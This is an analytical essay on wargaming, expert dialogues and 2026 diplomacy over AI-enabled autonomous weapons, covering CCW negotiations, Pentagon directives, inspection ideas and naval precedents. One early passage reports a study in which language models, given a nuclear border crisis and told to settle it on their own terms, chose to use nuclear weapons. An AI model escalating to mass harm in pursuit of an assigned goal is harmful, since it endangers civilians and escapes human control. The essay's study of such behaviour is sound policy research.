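A game's sponsor usually has a say in its scenario and sometimes has an interest in its result. Rubel observed a large Naval War College game in 2000 that was meant to explore fast decisions by networked forces. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions that allowed the American players to strike first and win decisively. The official report praised speed of command, but Rubel thinks the leadership was played too unrealistically for the game to support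 that judgement. An exercise on AI-assisted command could easily repeat the mistake if it tested how much time the software saves but assumed that presidents always decide without hesitation.

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recalls watching a senior officer and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes on a game halfway through, over the director's objections. Nobody could properly compare the results from before and after the change. On another occasion, a sponsor's staff told him their chief's top priority, but when he insisted on meeting the chief, the chief contradicted them. Downes-Martin also lists three conditions that investigators have found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects others to reproduce the experiment exactly. All three can apply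 to a wargame, although that doesn't make it fraudulent.

A sponsor can affect the result by setting the players' goal. League and Dawson gave language models a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and the models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When told to settle the dispute on its own terms, that side used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Still, a ministry may be able to get the alarming or calming result it wants by changing one sentence of the briefing.

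Sponsors may also ignore a game's results. When the Japanese navy rehearsed its 1942 attack on Midway, its umpires revived a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Historians often cite this as proof of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires, because a lucky dice roll had given the bombers a hit that would have been very unlikely in practice. He is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored someone's question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet during the attack. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. They did not even add search flights in the direction from which the ambush came.

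*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a group of professional wargamers, proposes that an independent board review a game's assumptions, adjudication and analysis. It would let sponsors play the enemy, but not their own side or the umpire, and would require that the sponsor's side be able to lose. For a group working on AI weapons, this would mean that whoever drafts a rule should try to break it while someone else judges the attempt.

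Publishing the materials lets outsiders do some of this checking. UNIDIR has published its scenarios, and de Nooijer and Stolk have published their rulebook. The Hoover Institution wants to build an open archive of wargames, according to its *Shall We Play a Game?*. CSIS has published its design and named its funders, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Carnegie Corporation. Nothing suggests that the funders influenced the findings. But CSIS went on to urge the national security community to stop worrying about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and start building applications. Readers can use what CSIS published to judge how well its two exercises support that advice.

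### What nobody thought of

Somebody did ask the right question at Midway. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed to a harder problem, that people can't list the things that would never occur to them. Careful analysis doesn't help much, because analysts only examine possibilities they have thought of.

One of the best arguments for playing a game is that an opponent has a different imagination and a reason to use it. In the convoy case, only a player trying to save trucks thought of using smoke. But a game can add only the ideas of the people present, and only if the rules let them act on those ideas. Players in the CSIS exercise chose from a menu of 24 responses, so they could not do anything the designers had not thought of. CSIS deliberately limited the choices to make the two groups easier to compare.

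A group therefore has to decide whether to look for surprises or measure an effect. It could start with a few open games, in which players may attempt anything, and put the best ideas on a menu of options for a larger series. Inviting different people to each open game would help more than inviting the same experts again. Rubel notes that senior experts often make much the same comments in game after game, which then look like repeated findings.

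### Secret performance, changing software

Armies rarely disclose how often their recognition software is wrong, and rival experts can't be expected to tell each other. An umpire in a joint game therefore guesses the error rate or uses a manufacturer's figures. Even the army that owns the weapon may not know the rate if it has never tested the weapon in the conditions the scenario describes.

To get around this, the militaries could play the joint game with invented figures, and each could repeat it at home with real ones. The delegations could then report only whether the rule still worked. Their rivals would have to trust the answer, but each government would know whether the rule suited its own weapons. League and Dawson consider access to classified information crucial for serious research on AI in wargames, but some public evidence is also available. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020),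 in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, suggest studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

Even correct figures go out of date as AI models and weapons change. Experts took nearly two years to write the testing practices of December 2024, long enough for developers to replace a language model several times. The RAND game of 2020 treated remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles as separate types, but a drone that steers itself when jamming cuts its link fits neither. A rule based on that distinction would need review.

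League and Dawson recommend that researchers keep a copy of one model so that an update doesn't spoil their study, but admit that this may exclude the newest models, which could be the ones decision-makers use. For a rule about weapons, it is more practical to write down the assumption behind it, for example that the drone stops attacking when it loses its link. When an update makes the assumption false, the group knows it has to play the scenario again.

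### Rivals in the same room

An officer in a game with a rival state may have good reason to mislead the organisers, whereas participants in most research have little to gain by it. If his navy sets its drone boats to return fire automatically, he may not want to reveal it, so he plays a commander who waits for orders. In the game, a hotline then gives both sides enough time to talk, but in reality the boats would have fired before anyone picked up the phone. He may also exaggerate his side's resolve in the hope of deterring the rival state.

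Participants know that others are watching. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, and said, "We actually want to impart information." The official saw a report through Chinese intelligence as a faster way to reach Beijing. That may be good diplomacy, but it makes the game harder to interpret, because a move made for foreign analysts shows what the player wants them to believe, which may differ from what the player's government would do.

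Some findings hold regardless of the participants' motives. If an officer finds a loophole in a draft rule, the loophole exists whatever his reasons for looking. But he has the least reason to mention the loopholes his own side would like to use. Having the delegations swap roles would help, because each would then look for ways the other might cheat.

Designing the game jointly would deal with the hidden doctrine more directly. Before play, the two delegations could write the doctrine of both invented navies together, including when their boats may fire, so no one would have to reveal or disguise their own country's rules. Each side could also supply an umpire, and the two umpires could record every ruling on which they disagreed. The US-China and China-Europe groups have drafted texts together, but the public accounts do not describe a game that both sides designed.

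The result of such a game would be conditional. For example, a hotline might prove useless if either navy lets its boats return fire within five seconds, but useful if both require an officer's approval. Each government could check privately which condition applies to its own fleet.

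## Have governments adopted the rules?

No government is publicly known to have adopted the draft Code of Conduct, the December 2024 testing practices or CNAS's measures for drone boats. Official texts contain similar ideas, and the unofficial talks may have contributed to them, but even without the talks, officials would probably have thought of keeping humans in control and testing weapons before use. Stronger evidence of influence would be an official text that cites a group's draft, a negotiator who describes using it, or an unusual detail that appears in both texts, such as the requirement that developers put a number on "negligible" errors.

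The route from expert meetings to a government ban is well documented for blinding lasers. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four expert meetings on laser weapons that could blind soldiers, and it published the findings in 1993. In 1995, the members of the CCW banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Blinding lasers were an easier subject than AI weapons, though, because few armies had fielded them and none badly needed them.

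### The Biden-Xi statement

The best candidate for a similar success with AI is the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed on that principle and had ways to pass it on to both governments.

However, the unofficial dialogue isn't needed to explain the American half of the statement. The Biden administration had already promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. The dialogue could therefore have affected only what China was willing to say and when.

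Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states had endorsed a document on military AI that included human control of nuclear decisions. China attended but didn't endorse it. It may have objected to other parts of the document or preferred to promise human control directly to the United States. The second explanation would fit a principle that Chinese and American experts had discussed privately for years, but it would also fit ordinary bargaining before a summit. The two governments had also held their own official talks on AI in Geneva that May.

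The dialogue probably helped Chinese officials understand what the Americans meant by human control, but no public evidence shows that it produced the statement. A memo from CISS to the foreign ministry, or a Chinese negotiator's recollection, could show whether it did.

The statement also required little change from either government, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch nuclear weapons. It set up no inspections and did not cover software that selects which warnings reach a president.

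### Fewer signatures for voluntary principles

The Seoul summit was the second in the REAIM series on responsible military AI. These summits produce voluntary declarations, which should be easier to accept than a treaty.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
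| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The declaration from A Coruña covers human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Most of it could have come from an expert working group. The declaration is not legally binding, but 50 of the 85 governments at the summit did not endorse it. Some may have declined because the texts had become more specific over the three summits, or because relations between the United States and its European allies had worsened by 2026.

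### What the diplomats cut

The CCW expert group had to finish its text in September 2026. In August, the ICRC welcomed the chair's draft report and its "carefully crafted formulations", although it wanted several additions. Turkey told the September session that the chair had brought the work to "the threshold of consensus", according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, but only after delegates removed much of what supporters of a treaty valued.

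IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises a Washington Post investigation of the final day of the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions.

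Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms most of the deletions and also attributes them to states including Russia and the United States. It does not mention the removal of human review of targets, so that claim rests on the Post's account. The convoy at the canal bridge shows what each change could mean for an officer.

| Subject | September 2026 report | What it could mean for the convoy drone |
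|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Kept | Both officers can still cite the phrase for opposite decisions |
| Systems that cannot comply with IHL | Restrictions kept | A drone that no setting could make lawful would still be restricted |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Removed | An analyst would have had to check the vehicle before the attack |
| Predictability and reliability | Removed | The officer could have asked how the drone behaves in thick cloud |
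| Explainability and traceability | Removed | The army would have needed a way to find out why the drone hit a lorry |
| Design and development | References removed | The text would have applied more clearly to the engineers who decide what the drone does when its link fails |
| International law generally | Narrowed to IHL | Human rights law, which governs police use of the same drone, is no longer covered |

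These deletions don't cancel states' existing duties under other treaties. For example, parties to Additional Protocol I, which do not include the United States, must still review the legality of a new weapon while they develop it.

The provision on human review would have done the most to settle the two officers' disagreement. On a strict reading, it would have required the second officer's approach and ruled out the first's. It might also have ruled out the Harpy, because its crew can't review a radar the weapon hasn't found yet. States that own or want such weapons had reason to object.

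The provision would have been much easier to apply to decision-support software. IANS also cites an earlier Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If a careful review took half an hour, 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working at any one time throughout the day. A large military could staff that, although it might still object to the delay.

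### The November compromise

In August 2018, the United States and Russia thwarted an attempt in the CCW to move towards binding restrictions, according to *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (Klare, 2018). The CCW's next review conference, in December 2021, also ended without a conclusive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

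Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end. Human Rights Watch reported 76 by September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. That is 55% of the parties, a majority but far from the consensus the convention requires.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the review conference that opened on 16 November to start negotiating a binding instrument. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, describes how Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure.

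Delegates reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement remained possible.

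This changes the group's task but postpones the main disagreement. A government that opposes binding rules can help write the text for two years and then refuse to make it law. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The General Assembly decides by vote, so opponents could not block that resolution as they could have in the CCW.

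### Rules the Pentagon wrote for itself

A government can adopt a working group's ideas more easily in a national directive, which needs no foreign consent. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Ruben Gallego, who wrote to the defence secretary to warn against a rushed revision, says it also provides for geographical limits and a way to terminate an engagement (Gallego 2026). A group that had played through the convoy case might write much the same rules. But the Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, before any of the dialogues described here, so American participants may have brought these ideas to the talks rather than learned them there.

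On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. IANS reported that the Pentagon had still not released a new version by late September. Gallego asked what would protect troops if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, since people still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

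Other Pentagon documents had already moved towards greater autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a January memo apparently dropped a requirement concerning operators' judgement. In April, the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to another passage, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

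A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which advises the US military's senior leaders, said the revision drew on lessons from "exercises, wargames" and other sources. None of the unofficial groups can point to such a direct official acknowledgement of influence, and this one concerns a doctrine under which machines are expected to do more. The spokesperson didn't say which games mattered or what happened in them. Militaries also use wargames to find ways to win, and a player who loses because a human took too long to approve a shot may conclude that human approval shouldn't be required.

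The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February 2026.

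Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Still, the survey suggests that a sensible rule can fail because nobody is assigned to apply it. A working group that proposes monitoring after deployment could also specify which office will do it and how many people that office needs.

Suppliers have tried to impose limits too. Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

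### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States announced an official channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Axios reported that Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement reported by the Express Tribune called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments could discuss quite different subjects under those names. The unofficial groups had run into the same problem with the terms "platform" and "system".

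The channel resembles the earlier IAPS proposal for governments to notify each other of incidents. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that officials took the idea from any particular group.

A communication channel between militaries also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A working group could simulate this by giving two teams a channel and telling one not to answer. The other team would find out whether it had any other way to show that an incident was an accident.

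### Why a good rule can fail

The simplest obstacle to adopting the rules is military advantage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones have caused about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A rule that stops a drone when it loses its radio link, like the one for the convoy, would let an enemy stop drones by jamming the link. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, to be led by a four-star officer, and its leaders will have good reasons to resist such a rule.

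An agreement reached by consensus is more likely to affect the weapons that the main military powers use, because those powers have accepted it. But states that want an agreement have to weaken the text until the most reluctant government accepts it, as the deletions in September show.

Governments that mistrust each other find it hard to act even on shared interests. For example, two navies may both want their drone boats to wait for human approval before firing, but each may expect the other to secretly remove that restriction and therefore prefer to fire first. Inspections could help, but autonomous weapons are unusually hard to inspect.

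Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could count the other side's missiles and watch them being destroyed. But a drone boat that needs human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. Suppose a navy has 1,000 boats and has secretly removed the approval step from 50 of them. Inspectors who could read the software on 20 randomly chosen boats would have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one violation. If they checked 60 boats, the chance would be about 96%.

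That would work well for missiles, which take a long time to replace. But the navy could restore the approval step on all 50 boats before the inspectors arrived and remove it after they left, so their report would be accurate only for the day of the visit. The navy would also have to show a rival the code that controls when its weapons fire, and the rival could use it to look for ways to fool the weapons.

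A digital fingerprint could help without revealing the code. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the software, and changing even one line of code changes the string. If a navy deposited the fingerprint with a third party, investigators could later check whether a captured or wrecked boat had been running the declared version. This could expose a false claim about the boat's software after an accident, but it wouldn't show what the declared version does or what the other boats were running. The navy would also need to deposit a new fingerprint after every update.

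### Rules for ships and sailors

An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating behaviour that the other side can see. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other closely enough to collide. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required the two countries' ships to keep well clear of each other and banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The navies also agreed to give notice of dangerous exercises, and they met every year to review complaints.

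The agreement did not limit the number of ships or the weapons on board, so neither navy had to give up anything it might need in a war. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying. Both navies also had a reason to comply, because a collision could kill their own sailors.

The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, during a dispute over the right to sail there. The incident did not start a war, and the agreement survived. A similar rule for drone boats would probably also fail to stop a government that wanted a collision.

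A minimum distance for drone boats may also have less support from the crews who have to follow it, because an officer ashore who sends a drone boat too close to a rival risks equipment rather than his own sailors. The rule would still protect the people on the other ship, so a drone boat should perhaps keep further away from a crewed ship than from another drone. Both sides could measure that distance without seeing any software.

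The 1972 agreement is better evidence for this kind of rule than for using unofficial talks to write one. The two navies negotiated it officially, and its drafters included officers who knew what ships were doing to each other at sea. A working group could work out safe distances and signals, but serving officers would still have to turn them into orders.

### What expert manuals achieve

Experts can also write rules for lawyers to use without waiting for states to agree. The best-known example is the *Tallinn Manual*, which international lawyers wrote in a personal capacity at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The first edition (2013) set out 95 rules on how existing law applies to cyberwarfare. The second (2017) had 154 rules and also covered cyber operations in peacetime. The experts recorded their disagreements in a commentary, so readers can see where the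 law is unclear.

States have argued with the manual's rules. In 2018, for example, Britain's attorney general said current law contains no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, though the manual's second edition had included one. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied 11 cyber operations for *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules. But many governments have since published their own views on the law, and the manual gave their lawyers a list of questions to answer.

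A manual on AI-enabled weapons could be useful in the same way. It could take UNIDIR's convoy scenario, specify a drone, and record why some lawyers would permit the launch and others would not. UNIDIR had good reasons to avoid publishing verdicts, but those reasons would not apply to an independent group. Governments that disagreed would have to explain whether they objected to the interpretation of the law or to an assumption about the drone.

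Western lawyers dominated the first Tallinn group, and other governments could easily dismiss a manual on autonomous weapons written by a similar group. The format of the parallel Chinese and American glossaries may be better.

### Modest rules or a treaty?

Supporters of modest rules can point out that every attempt to start binding negotiations in the CCW has failed. Two navies could agree on signals for drone boats without asking the other 126 parties, and each could see whether the other complied. If that worked, the officers involved might trust each other enough to discuss more difficult rules.

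Treaty advocates reply that such steps use up time while the weapons spread. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, argued before the review conference that states already had a text they could start negotiating from. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors can buy or even build autonomous weapons. An understanding between the American and Chinese navies would do nothing about that, while a treaty could at least require its members to control production and sales.

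The criticism that voluntary rules delay a treaty is fair when governments offer them in its place, as the United States did in November, because the same delegates could not have worked on both in the same meetings. The criticism is much less convincing against a naval agreement, which different officials would negotiate elsewhere without affecting the CCW's timetable.

A naval agreement on safe distances may keep two fleets from starting a war by accident, but it wouldn't address the ICRC's main concern, the danger to civilians such as the driver of a grocery lorry near a canal bridge. Protecting them requires rules about targets and human review, which a rival would find much harder to check. A ban can still have some effect without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but it makes it harder for a government to fund, sell or openly use such weapons.

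The declarations from the REAIM summits lost the support of China and then the United States, which also makes it doubtful that states will readily accept modest rules. The naval precedent suggests that governments accept a rule when it solves a problem their own forces have. A rule on how a captain should respond to an approaching uncrewed boat has a better chance of acceptance than general principles about responsible AI, which may not solve such a problem.

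States that want binding limits could also pursue them outside the current UN framework. Some observers and former military officers told InfoCom that governments should be ready to consider this. Campaigners and sympathetic governments took that route with anti-personnel mines, which more than 120 states agreed to ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, five European countries close to Russia, including Finland and Poland, began to withdraw, so states may leave even a binding ban when they feel threatened.

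A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restore the provision on human review of targets that delegates reportedly deleted in September. It would bind only the states that joined, and the countries that insisted on the deletion would probably stay out. The treaty might still affect their forces in operations with an ally that had joined, because the ally's officers could refuse to pass target data to a weapon that attacked without human review.
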